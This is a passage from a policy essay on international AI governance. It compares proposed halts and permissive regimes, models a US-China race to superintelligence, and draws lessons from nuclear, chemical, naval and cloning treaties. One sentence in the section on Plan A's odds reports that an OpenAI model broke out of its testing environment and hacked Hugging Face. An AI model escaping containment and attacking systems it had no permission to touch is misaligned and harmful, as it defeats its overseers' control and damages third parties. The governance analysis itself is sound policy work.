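The critic objects that this is hardly a procedure. Governments usually sign agreements to replace such contests with rules, and they would hesitate to leave their data centres vulnerable to a rival without knowing how to settle a dispute. The procedure may be missing because any tiebreaker that suited the United States would tend not to suit China.

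One of the scenario's authors answered that the team had debated how much structure to prescribe and would welcome a better scheme, but thought even a loose arrangement would be a significant improvement on the present. Kokotajlo's historical model is the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union in the Second World War. Their staffs planned the war together through constant contact rather than a signed set of rules, even though they spied on each other. The comparison helps explain the lack of formal rules, but those allies had no doubt that they shared an enemy, whereas American and Chinese officials might disagree about whether a particular AI system was dangerous at all.

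MIRI's council could also deadlock, but under MIRI's draft a very large training run would stay illegal until both countries agreed to change the rules. Plan A also requires both countries to agree before the ceiling on capability is raised, but it lets a company use a new training method until other governments press hard enough for a ban. A deadlock over a new method would therefore leave it in use.

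### A treaty based on audits

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a looser arrangement, a conditional AI safety treaty with no planned pause and no fixed ceiling on capability. Anyone who develops a model above a compute threshold would have to submit to audits. AI safety institutes, which several governments have set up to study and test advanced AI, would set and revise the threshold.

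The institutes would test each large model at intervals during its development. They could also ask the developer for a safety case showing that the risk stays below a stated number. Accredited private firms could check the developer's security and risk management. Cloud companies would identify their customers and report how much compute each used, while governments tracked sales of chips and inspected data centres. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian models, and it would need both the United States and China as members.

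If the institutes found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, its government would have to make the developer pause. The proposal is less clear about what happens when the institutes cannot tell. Scholefield and colleagues write that the institutes should be convinced that a model is acceptable, but also that a pause follows when they determine that it is not. In uncertain cases, development would stop if developers have to convince the institutes, but continue if the institutes have to establish the danger. This matters because Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that tests cannot yet certify that a system is safe. Strict institutes could therefore halt development of every model above the threshold, while lenient ones could allow almost all of them.

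The treaty leaves the institutes to set the threshold. Other proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set theirs between 10²¹ and 10²⁵ FLOP. Proposals also differ in what a threshold triggers. MIRI would ban training at 10²⁴ FLOP, whereas Robert Trager and colleagues would start to regulate it at that level.

Some of these proposals reserve the largest training runs for a single international laboratory. Tolga Bilge's draft treaty would let only a joint laboratory train models above 10²³ FLOP and would ban all training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Such a laboratory would end the race between companies, but the regime would still be permissive, because somebody could keep building more capable general AI. Scholefield and colleagues would not exempt an international laboratory from their audits.

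### Where a halt ends and a permissive regime begins

| Design | Forbidden | Allowed | Who decides | When the rules relax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krueger's plan | Advanced AI chips and the factories that make them | Ordinary computers | Left open | Left open |
| MIRI's draft | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP; research towards superintelligence | Existing models, smaller runs, narrow applications | US-China council, unanimously | When the council agrees that development is safe |
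| Plan S | Research to make frontier AI more capable | AI at the level already reached | Member governments | After several years, with a plan for restarting |
| Plan A* | Rapid growth in compute | More capable AI through slower algorithmic progress | Left open | Left open |
| Plan A | AI above a rising ceiling; secret frontier research | More capable AI up to top-expert level, then a pause | National regulators and bargaining between governments | As the US and China raise the ceiling; after the pause, when they trust AI enough |
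| Conditional treaty | Models that auditors judge too risky | Other models, with audits above a threshold | AI safety institutes | As models pass their audits |

Krueger's plan, MIRI's draft and Plan S are halts, and the other three designs are permissive. MIRI's draft is the least obvious case, because it allows new training. Scher and colleagues expect that by the time an agreement took effect, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would be more capable, perhaps much more, than one trained with the same compute in 2025. Their draft remains a halt as long as such models are less capable than the best existing ones. If better algorithms let a permitted run surpass those, the council would have to lower the limit, or the halt would become a slow permissive regime.

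In 2037, developers under Plan A would face much the same rule as under MIRI's draft: nobody may build anything more capable. But the two plans stop development at different levels. MIRI's draft stops it before AI can automate AI research, because Scher and colleagues fear that AI could then improve itself far beyond human ability within months. Plan A lets development continue until AI can do the work of the best human researchers, and then relies on that AI to help make superintelligence safe.

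Governments could also start with one design and switch to another. Mowshowitz quotes Nate Soares of MIRI, who doubts that Plan A would work as written but thinks it might produce evidence alarming enough to make world leaders switch to Plan S. Soares expects people who work with AI on the alignment problem to arrive at wrong answers, so the switch would depend on those people heeding the warning signs. The switch would also come late. A shutdown in 2029 would stop AI before it reached the level of top experts, but by 2035 governments would have to shut down development in a world that already had billions of advanced chips, AI as good as the best human researchers and an economy that depended on both.

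## Whether rival states would agree to limits

All of these regimes need the consent of the United States and China. The usual argument that the two countries would not agree is that neither will hold back while the other might get ahead.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this argument. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When μ is small, teams differ little in capability, so a team can easily overtake its rivals by taking fewer precautions.

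Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e measures enmity, so a team does not mind who wins when e = 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Taking a win from a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ on average. The price is a higher risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. That costs it ε/n, because each team wins one time in n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

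s = μ / (e × n)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams take every precaution. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
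| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity between them both raise the risk here, and so does teams' knowledge of their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety precautions to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind does the same to stay in front. However, extra teams reduce the risk if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams cut precautions, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals.

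These results are a problem for Plan A, which aims to bring more companies in more countries to the frontier and require them to publish their research. If the deal collapsed, there would be more competitors, and they would know more about each other. A halt needs less of this knowledge, since inspectors could count chips without learning how good anyone's research was. But the model describes teams that cannot make agreements. While a deal holds, each side relies on openness to see that the other is keeping its word. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects to reduce enmity, and they warn that secrecy can hinder an agreement.

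### If winning could be fatal

Governments might keep racing even if they understood the danger. The teams in the model understand it perfectly but still cut back on safety, because each accepts a little more risk for a better chance of winning.

In the model, however, teams cannot agree to stop, and a team that takes every precaution is always safe. Changing these assumptions changes the incentives. Two bitter rivals (e = 1) who know nothing about capabilities each have a 50 percent chance of winning and, if they win, a 50 percent chance of building a safe AI, so the race is worth 0.25 to each. If they value a world without superintelligence at, say, 0.6, both would rather stop. But if one stops, the other can take every precaution without fear of losing, build a safe AI and get 1, so each has a reason to cheat.

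If nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, and even a patient developer would succeed only 30 percent of the time, cheating is worth 0.3, less than the 0.6 from keeping the agreement. Each side would still race if it expected the other to, because it would get nothing from a rival's success. So both would still need verification, but mainly to reassure each other.

This works only if both governments believe they could lose control of a superintelligence. A government that trusts its own engineers to control one would still expect to gain by cheating. The AI researcher Richard Ngo has criticised Plan A for describing AI development as a race with China, since a country that loses control of its AI has won nothing. In an August 2026 podcast interview with Lawfare, a legal and national security publication, Kokotajlo conceded that Ngo might be right. He said that he and his co-authors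 had written about a race because policymakers in Washington think in those terms.

Governments show little sign of fearing the consequences of winning the race to superintelligence. Chatham House, a British think tank, describes superintelligence as a prize that would give the winner an unmatched strategic advantage, and as an existential risk "should the race be lost". In the model's terms, that is enmity close to 1. Some Americans' enmity may be above 1, meaning they would prefer a disaster to their rival's success, a case Armstrong and colleagues leave out. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz cites a critic who thinks the plan ignores the many people in the United States who regard Chinese authoritarianism as the real existential threat. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), RAND expects the race between the United States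 and China to intensify as general AI comes closer.

### What governments have agreed so far

The United States and China have not agreed to limit how capable anyone's AI may become. Most of what they have agreed concerns communication. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from Tsinghua University, recounts how officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should always control nuclear weapons. In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue between their governments.

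The new dialogue began that September as part of the two countries' trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington later that month, the two sides agreed to open the incident channel and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The summit brought no major breakthrough, but analysts thought its working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

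In Shenzhen in November, the two leaders went a little further. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human being involved. This limits how armed forces use AI, but both countries could keep the pledge and still build more capable systems, including military ones. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the pledge will work. A ban or a ceiling would also need a definition of superintelligence, but the leaders did not go into one when they discussed the subject, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

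The United States is trying to slow China's AI development through legal restrictions rather than by agreement. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that very strict export controls would be a moderate version of Plan B, which is to fight China's progress instead of making a deal.

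At home, the Trump administration has a voluntary accord with AI companies. Such an accord can produce audits and information, but it cannot stop a company that decides to go ahead. Trump says he opposes going further because regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). A bill in Congress to ban superintelligence would be a real limit if it passed, but it would not bind China.

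China talks more favourably about international governance, but it has not offered to accept limits either. Its top diplomat has said that Beijing is "accelerating the establishment" of a global AI cooperation organisation, according to the news site Semafor. Such an organisation could spread AI as easily as restrain it. Chatham House judges that China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential training processes or model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. If so, China would find Plan A's published research and foreign auditors especially hard to accept.

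Chinese scholars also recommend modest steps. In the Tsinghua collection, Xiao Qian proposes more expert dialogue, better communication about incidents and joint discussion of safety testing. Sun Chenghao would start with subjects less sensitive than nuclear and other strategic weapons, because he thinks low trust and the difficulty of verification rule out much openness about those weapons in the near term. Neither scholar proposes a limit on AI capability.

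The United Nations has created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel can inform governments and the dialogue can bring them together, but Chatham House points out that the UN generally cannot override states on technology. The UN also works by consensus, which tends to limit agreements to what the least willing member will accept.

### Why a government might refuse a deal it could verify

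Better verification would not necessarily make rival states agree to limits. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that monitoring can show whether a country has broken an agreement, but cannot give it a reason to sign one or to stay in it as technology, leaders and relative power change. Two countries that both fear uncontrolled AI can still disagree about who keeps the lead, who sees the other's research, who sets the limits and who gets the profits.

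Plan A answers these questions in a way that should appeal to China, because Chinese companies would get access to American algorithms and time to catch up. Friedman thinks those concessions would make the deal unacceptable in Washington. But Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. If no division of the benefits satisfies both sides, there will be no agreement for inspectors to verify.

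He also doubts that either government could do what the plan requires. The United States would have to direct private laboratories and data centres as firmly as China directs its industries, but Congress controls the money, courts protect property, state governments influence energy and construction, and the Senate must consent to formal treaties. China would have to accept independent audits and disclose work with military links. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have their own interests, and each could demand something in return for helping to control the chip supply.

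China may not think it needs a deal. Plan A assumes that by 2029 Chinese leaders will see the United States pulling away. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* estimates the American lead in AI models at about eight months, and argues that this lead may not grow and that Beijing might not recognise a fatal disadvantage in time. It adds that the danger from AI would still be diffuse and uncertain, whereas signing would carry a definite risk, because each country could then cripple the other's economy by destroying its data centres.

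One of the scenario's authors replied that if China were catching up, it would have less reason to want a deal, but the United States would have more. In his view, the country falling behind usually wants an agreement more than the leader does. But both governments must agree, so the best time for a deal may be when neither is sure who is ahead and both are afraid of losing. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the same uncertainty also makes the race less dangerous.

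Friedman's argument is strong against the idea that a technical solution would produce a political one. It supports the first position less well, because it concerns one demanding plan. He thinks cooperation with China is possible and favours a series of smaller agreements.

### The odds that Plan A's authors give it

Plan A is a proposal that its authors don't expect governments to adopt. Friedman and the website Timewell both report the authors' estimate of the chance as 3 to 15 percent. Timewell adds that they consider a full-speed race the most likely outcome, at 25 to 50 percent. They have also given 5 to 20 percent for Plan A "or something like it", and the looser description may explain the higher numbers.

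Kokotajlo put the chance of Plan A at 15 percent, the top of the narrower range, until July 2026. That month, an OpenAI model broke out of its testing environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Afterwards he raised his estimate to 18 percent and cut the chance of a full-speed race from 30 to 20 percent, according to Lawfare. Only three of the ten points he took from the race therefore went to Plan A. The rest went to other courses, which could include a shutdown, a slightly more cautious race or sabotage of China's programme.

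These numbers are personal judgments by people who would like the plan to succeed. Even so, they are hard to reconcile with a confident version of the first position. An 18 percent chance is small, but it does not justify treating agreement as impossible, and it excludes agreements very different from Plan A.

### How positions could change

A worse accident could move governments much further. Chatham House thinks that substantial and lasting AI governance may emerge only from a crisis, when doing nothing is clearly worse for politicians than coordinating. Mowshowitz says the American government's response to Mythos, an Anthropic model, would have sounded just as fantastical a few months earlier as Plan A does to its critics now.

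But an accident could also make agreement harder. Xiao Qian warns that governments may struggle to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack, and could mistake a cyber incident for intentional escalation. If an American model damaged Chinese infrastructure, Beijing might respond by speeding up its own AI development. The incident channel would help by letting Washington quickly explain what had happened. A crisis could also come too late to help if the first accident that frightened everyone was one nobody could contain.

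Pressure for limits can build without an accident. Public opinion favours slowing down, and Kokotajlo sees a lot of demand for regulation in the United States regardless of what China does. He was also encouraged by a petition from about 1,000 AI company employees, who wanted the government to be able to slow AI development and coordinate this with other countries. By his account, OpenAI and Anthropic said the idea was reasonable, though a company can support giving the government this power without supporting its use. None of this shows how much people would sacrifice to slow AI down, or whether Americans would accept Chinese inspectors in their data centres.

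Kokotajlo now regrets that nothing important happens in his scenario before the deal with China. He thinks the United States is more likely to adopt good rules at home first and then invite China to match them, whereas American opponents of regulation say the United States cannot act until China does. He also believes that Chinese progress depends heavily on American progress, so American rules would slow both. If he is right, slowing down is less dangerous than the race model implies, because a leader that slows down also slows the team behind it. But nobody can be sure how long China would keep depending on American research.

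Friedman would build an agreement in stages. The first steps could include notifying each other of important developments, giving inspectors managed access to declared civilian computing clusters, jointly testing for a few catastrophic capabilities, and keeping humans in control of nuclear decisions. The United States could relax some export controls in return for Chinese compliance. Each concession would be reversible, third parties would help settle disputes, and members could withdraw after a notice period. Sun Chenghao similarly suggests widening the agreement on nuclear weapons, first to other nuclear powers such as Britain, France and Russia, and later to other strategic weapons.

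Small steps let each side see whether the other keeps its promises, without risking its whole economy. Diplomats are already taking some of these steps, but the process is slow. It took 28 months from the first meeting in Geneva to reach an agreement on an incident channel, while Kokotajlo expects AI to fully automate its own research by about the end of 2028. At the present pace, the two governments would still be exchanging information when he thinks they would need limits. A staged approach therefore makes more sense for people who expect slower progress in AI, or who think a crisis would speed up the later stages.

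### Whether a halt would be easier to sell

Plan A argues that its approach is preferable to a shutdown, partly because a shutdown would be hard to win support for. The plan offers more to companies, citizens and China. Semafor's article on Plan A compares its politics to a fairy tale, but suggests that a promise of prosperity might persuade people better than the AI safety movement's usual appeal to fear.

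A permissive regime is harder to explain than a halt. Mowshowitz expects that most people who discuss Plan A will not read it and will reduce it to a few sentences about slowing AI down, making a deal with China and monitoring compute. Axios' reporter summarised its message as "slow everything down". If that is all people hear, Plan A will attract much of the opposition that a halt would, without the advantage of a simple demand. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* argues that once AI is the main issue in an election, the candidate with the simplest solution wins, and notes that the United States once banned alcohol. He expects the simple solution to be a government takeover of the AI companies, but a ban would fit his argument equally well.

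A halt also leaves governments less to bargain over. Under a permissive regime, they must agree on who may build what, when to raise the limit and who gets to see the research, and must keep doing so for years. A halt can apply the same prohibition to everyone, which removes many of the disputes that Friedman describes.

Yet the same prohibition would hurt some countries more than others. Getting rid of advanced chips would destroy an industry that the United States and its partners dominate. The United States and China would then compete more over other goods, and *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* lists electric cars, batteries, solar panels and industrial robots among those in which China already leads. China might therefore find Krueger's plan easier to accept than the United States would. MIRI's draft would favor the United States, at least at first, because American companies could keep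 using the best existing models while the limit on training stopped Chinese companies from building equally good ones.

Industry would resist either kind of regime. The digital industry reportedly spent $175 million on lobbying in Brussels in 2025. Chatham House cites an estimate that the largest cloud companies would invest $527 billion in 2026, much of which depends on continued demand for AI. A strict halt would make many of those investments worthless, so companies would probably fight it hardest. Plan A would protect more of their sales but not their research secrets. A company with a large lead might dislike Plan A almost as much as a halt, while one that was behind could welcome the plan.

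Many other governments would have a clearer preference. According to Chatham House, developing countries often care more about getting access to AI than about regulating it, and middle powers worry about being shut out of an economy that depends on AI. Both groups would therefore probably prefer Plan A to MIRI's draft, and MIRI's draft to Krueger's plan. Krueger's plan would also close some of the most valuable factories in Taiwan and the Netherlands, whose cooperation either kind of regime would need.

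## What past bans and limits on technology show

Many of the objections to an AI agreement came up in 1946, when the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over atomic energy. That negotiation and the arms treaties that followed it test the claim that rivals cannot restrain a technology they value, and Krueger's claim that a ban is easier to enforce than a set of limits.

### The plan to put atomic energy under international ownership

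In early 1946, a committee under Dean Acheson, the second-ranking official in the US State Department, had to work out an American policy on atomic energy. Five consultants drafted *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* for the committee and finished it that March. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, led the consultants, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied many of the ideas.

The consultants unanimously rejected a plan under which every country would promise not to build bombs and international inspectors would check. Producing fuel for a power station takes mostly the same steps as producing explosive for a bomb, so any country with its own plants could switch from one to the other. Other countries would suspect it of doing so, which would give them a motive to start their own secret programmes.

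The consultants also doubted that inspection would work in practice. They cited an estimate that guarding a single uranium enrichment plant would take 300 inspectors, who would have to check on individual people as well as instruments and accounts. They thought good scientists would not want the job, and that inspectors who did no research would fall behind and be unable to search intelligently for devices based on principles they had never heard of.

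*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium mines, run the plants that made bomb material and do all research on atomic explosives. Countries could still do other research and run safer kinds of reactor under licence. A country would break the rules by opening its own uranium mine, whatever it planned to do with the ore. The report calls such a mine a "red light".

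Krueger's plan to get rid of AI chips relies on the same idea, because inspectors would look for a forbidden object without having to work out how anyone was using it. But the consultants did not want to stop the technology. They thought a ban on studying atomic weapons would be hard to enforce and dangerous in itself, because it would leave everyone ignorant of what was possible. Their plan is closest to the AI treaties that would reserve the largest training runs for one international laboratory. It permitted the technology but gave national governments a rule almost as simple as a ban. Somebody still had to decide which activities were dangerous, and the consultants expected their proposed Authority to keep revising that decision as the technology changed.

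### How the Baruch Plan failed

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch kept most of it but added punishments for violators, which no member of the Security Council could veto. He presented it in June 1946. Five days later, according to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed reversing the order, so that countries would first ban the possession, production and use of atomic weapons and only afterwards discuss how to check compliance.

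The order of the steps mattered because each side would be exposed while the controls were coming into force. Under the Baruch Plan, the Soviet Union would submit to a survey of its uranium at the start, while the United States still had its bombs. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, objected that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its uranium supplies and of its scientific progress, and that Baruch wanted it to give up both before going any further (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). Under Gromyko's proposal, the United States would give up its atomic bombs, its main counterweight to the Soviet army in Europe, before anyone could check whether Soviet scientists were building one.

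In December, ten of the twelve countries on the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and since the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, the plan had no chance of being adopted. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko as saying forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building one. Soviet scientists tested their first bomb in 1949.

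Zaidi and Dafoe think the negotiations would have failed even with better diplomacy. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years, so they felt little urgency about an arms race. Inspections thorough enough to satisfy Washington would have looked to Stalin like a threat to Soviet security. The two governments also distrusted each other over Poland, Germany and Iran.

The episode gives some support to the claim that rivals cannot restrain a technology they value, and little to Krueger's claim that bans are easier to enforce. Gromyko proposed about as simple a ban as possible, and the United States refused it because nobody could verify it. Still, this was one negotiation, between Stalin's Soviet Union and a United States that alone had the atomic bomb. The United States and China both have advanced AI, so an agreement between them would not require one country to give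 up a technology that only it had.

### Civil use under inspection

In 1968, governments settled on roughly the system that Lilienthal's group had rejected. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) let the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons keep them. Other members promised never to acquire any, and in return they could run their own reactors and even enrich uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects their facilities. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that the IAEA cannot punish anyone, but it can report a violation to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force.

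Nuclear weapons have spread less than President Kennedy feared in 1963, when he said that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea is the only country that joined and then built a bomb. The treaty is only part of the reason, because the superpowers also protected allies that gave up on building a bomb and threatened countries that did not.

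Inspectors have missed important violations. An Iranian opposition group, not the IAEA, exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. A 2015 agreement limited Iran's nuclear programme, whose technology could serve civilian or military purposes, and gave inspectors much more access. They found that Iran was complying, and it continued to comply for a while after the United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed sanctions. The US withdrawal, rather than undetected cheating, caused the agreement to break down.

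Disputes over the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty continue. Its review conference in May 2026 ended in deadlock over Iran, after the 2015 and 2022 conferences had each failed over a single regional issue, according to Goodman (2026) in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*. That November, Khotcholava (2026) still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy in *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation Treaty conference*.

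The NPT has a serious limitation as a model for AI because it mainly restrains countries weaker than the ones enforcing it. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, point out that powerful states like such arrangements because they preserve those states' advantage. Cheating also matters less, since the tenth country to get the bomb changes the balance of power far less than the first. The United States and China could use a similar treaty to keep advanced AI away from everyone else and still race each other.

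### Bans with and without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. Laboratories may still work with dangerous organisms for peaceful purposes, such as making vaccines. The treaty has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it but secretly ran a large weapons programme, which the rest of the world learned about from defectors. Negotiators later tried to add inspections, but the United States rejected their proposal, partly to protect companies' trade secrets.

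Governments signed the treaty banning biological weapons even though they could not check compliance because, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, they did not think a violation would threaten them much. Biological weapons can harm the side that uses them, and a country with nuclear weapons already had a better deterrent. British analysts at the time judged that germ warfare would add almost nothing to the effect of a hydrogen bomb.

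The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is also a ban, but it has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The civilian chemical industry still operates, and inspectors visit declared sites. Members have declared 97 chemical weapons factories, and Scher and colleagues note that inspectors have verified the destruction of most of them. By July 2023, members had also destroyed all their declared stockpiles. However, Syria used chemical weapons after joining in 2013, and the other members suspended some of its rights in response.

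Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another country at 12 hours' notice, and that country cannot refuse. No member has used this power, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). A right to inspect therefore does little by itself if governments are reluctant to accuse each other.

The chemical ban has clearly worked better than the biological one, and inspection is probably part of the reason. But neither treaty is a good precedent for a halt to AI, because both ban weapons and leave the underlying industry alone, as the NPT does for most of its members. Inspectors must still tell a forbidden activity from a permitted one that uses similar equipment, which is the problem Krueger wants to avoid. The closest precedent for his plan is international ownership of uranium mines, which nobody has tried.

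### Limits on numbers

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan to 315,000 tons, and France and Italy to 175,000 tons each. It also limited each new battleship to 35,000 tons. The treaty did not provide for inspections, but a battleship takes years to build and looks nothing like a merchant ship, so governments could rely on their own intelligence services. The navies scrapped many ships and largely kept to the battleship limits until Japan left the treaty at the end of 1936.

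The navies also competed to build cruisers, whose number the treaty did not limit, until a second treaty did so in 1930. The United States and Japan turned unfinished warships that they could no longer complete into aircraft carriers, the type of ship that would make battleships obsolete in the Second World War.

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) had a similar result. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of their long-range missile launchers, which each side could count by satellite. The agreement did not limit warheads, and both countries fitted several to each missile. Their arsenals became much more destructive without either side breaking the rules.

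A limit on AI chips has the same weakness, because better algorithms let each chip do more, much as extra warheads let each missile hit more targets. This weakness affects a halt as well as a regime that allows some development, unless the halt also removes most of the chips or prevents research on algorithms.

Later treaties between the superpowers did limit warheads and allowed far more intrusive checks. Under START I, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, inspectors permanently monitored certain missile facilities and could examine any vehicle large enough to hide a forbidden item. Great powers can therefore accept foreign inspectors at some of their most sensitive sites. But the inspections depended on relations between the two countries. Russia stopped inspections under the last of these treaties in 2022 and suspended its participation the next year, citing Western support for Ukraine.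 The treaty expired in February 2026.

These cases don't support a general rule that bans are easier to enforce than limits. Governments could check a limit on battleships from a distance, but they could not detect violations of a complete ban inside Soviet laboratories. Enforcement depended more on how easy the restricted object was to see. When the object is visible, a ban does have an advantage, because finding a single one proves a violation and nobody has to agree on a count. This is the best historical argument for banning advanced chip factories, which are large, rare and difficult to hide.

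### Human cloning

In the AI Futures Project's version of Plan S, AI research becomes as disreputable as human cloning. Scientists announced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1997, and nobody has since shown that a cloned human has been born. Many countries ban reproductive cloning, while some permit cloning embryos for medical research. Disagreement over such research stopped the United Nations from agreeing on a binding treaty, and in 2005 it adopted only a declaration. No international body inspects laboratories for human cloning, and the United States has no federal ban, so most of the restraint comes from national laws, professional disapproval and the danger to the child.

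There is also little demand for human cloning. A cloned baby would take as long to grow up as any other and would give a government no military advantage. Bans on cloning therefore do not show that governments could ban something most of them want. Disapproval has not stopped all related work, either. In 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of babies whose genes he had edited, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for it. An occasional violation like this is tolerable for cloning, but not for superintelligence if a single success could be catastrophic.

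### What studies of treaties have found

It is easy to choose historical cases that suit an argument. A 2022 meta-analysis by Steven Hoffman and colleagues instead combined the results of earlier studies of treaties on many subjects. According to Hoffman's account for Democracy Without Borders, the team searched 11 databases, sorted through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties, 82 of which gave enough detail for the statistical analysis. The team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its uncertainty. Z-statistics can be compared across subjects as different as child labour and pollution, but they show how clear an effect is rather than how large.

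Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that most treaties failed to do what governments intended, except those on trade and finance. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security had no measurable effect in the intended direction. Enforcement was the only design feature associated with better results among these treaties. In Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, Poirier defines enforcement as the possibility that a court, committee or other legal authority will impose a specific penalty. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no apparent difference.

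That seems to contradict Wasil and colleagues, who conclude from five case studies that verification is essential. Both could be right, since an inspector's report changes little if nobody acts on it. The statistics may also mislead, because governments are likely to insist on oversight where they most expect cheating, which would make treaties with oversight look ineffective. Governments may also accept penalties mainly where they already intend to comply, which would make enforcement look more effective than it is.

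The meta-analysis is also a poor guide to security agreements between two rivals. It covers only treaties with more than two countries, so it leaves out SALT and START, and it would leave out a deal between the United States and China. Where it found no effect, researchers had sometimes done too few good studies to detect one. It would be hard to show statistically, for instance, that a treaty had helped to prevent a nuclear war. Treaties negotiated by smaller groups, especially of fewer than about five countries, tended to do better, which is mildly encouraging for a deal between two powers.

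### What carries over to AI

Governments have found it easiest to give up weapons they did not much want. *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a 2025 comparison of AI with earlier weapons, describes chemical and biological weapons as unreliable, hard to control and replaceable by conventional arms for most purposes. Emery-Xu and colleagues find no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no substitute. The treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles fits this pattern, since the United States withdrew once such defences began to look workable.

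The Washington Naval Treaty is a partial exception. Battleships were then the most important naval weapons, and the treaty stopped the leading powers from building larger ones. But those powers already had large fleets and could develop other kinds of ship. Nuclear powers likewise agreed to limits when each had enough weapons to retaliate after an attack and more would add little. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more AI capability would stop being useful. If there is none, limiting AI would require American and Chinese leaders to give up more than any of these treaties did.

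Governments did not fight hard to keep biological weapons that might infect their own troops, and they would have as little use for superintelligence if they expected to lose control of it. But a halt would also forbid better AI that they think they can control and that armies and companies want. On this point, history supports a regime that forbids only the most dangerous systems, if governments can tell which those are.

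AI also has far more commercial value than atomic energy had in 1946, when there was no civilian nuclear industry to close down. Private companies lead AI development, and businesses already depend on the technology. The few factories that can make advanced chips are a modern counterpart to the mines in the consultants' plan. But Krueger's plan would dismantle an existing industry, whereas the consultants' plan would have prevented one from growing up under national control.

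Inspections could also be more sensitive for AI than for nuclear technology. An inspector at a nuclear plant learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. But a data centre may serve banks, drug companies and the armed forces at once, so an inspector who can see enough to detect cheating might also see many of their secrets.

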